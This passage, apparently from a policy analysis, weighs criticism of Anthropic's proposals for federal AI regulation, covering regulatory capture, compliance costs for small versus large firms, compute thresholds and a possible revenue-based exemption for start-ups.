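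Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called them "regulatory capture", which means that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. His concern about cost has some merit. If evaluations, audits and safety cases cost $5 million a year, they would take 10 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.05 per cent at one with sales of $10 billion. The more a law requires developers to prove, the larger big companies' advantage becomes, because they already employ people who can run the tests.

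McCandlish says the lower compute threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. This is some evidence against a purely selfish motive. However, outsiders cannot check the comparison, and a company can accept a burden that hurts its smaller competitors more. Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on liability and state laws but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

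Congress could protect start-ups with a revenue condition like California's. A small company might then train a dangerous model with efficient algorithms and rented chips without being subject to the main duties. Congress could cover that company with a lighter duty by requiring every developer above 10²⁵ operations to keep its compute records and show them to a regulator on request. Only large developers would have to prove that their models were safe.
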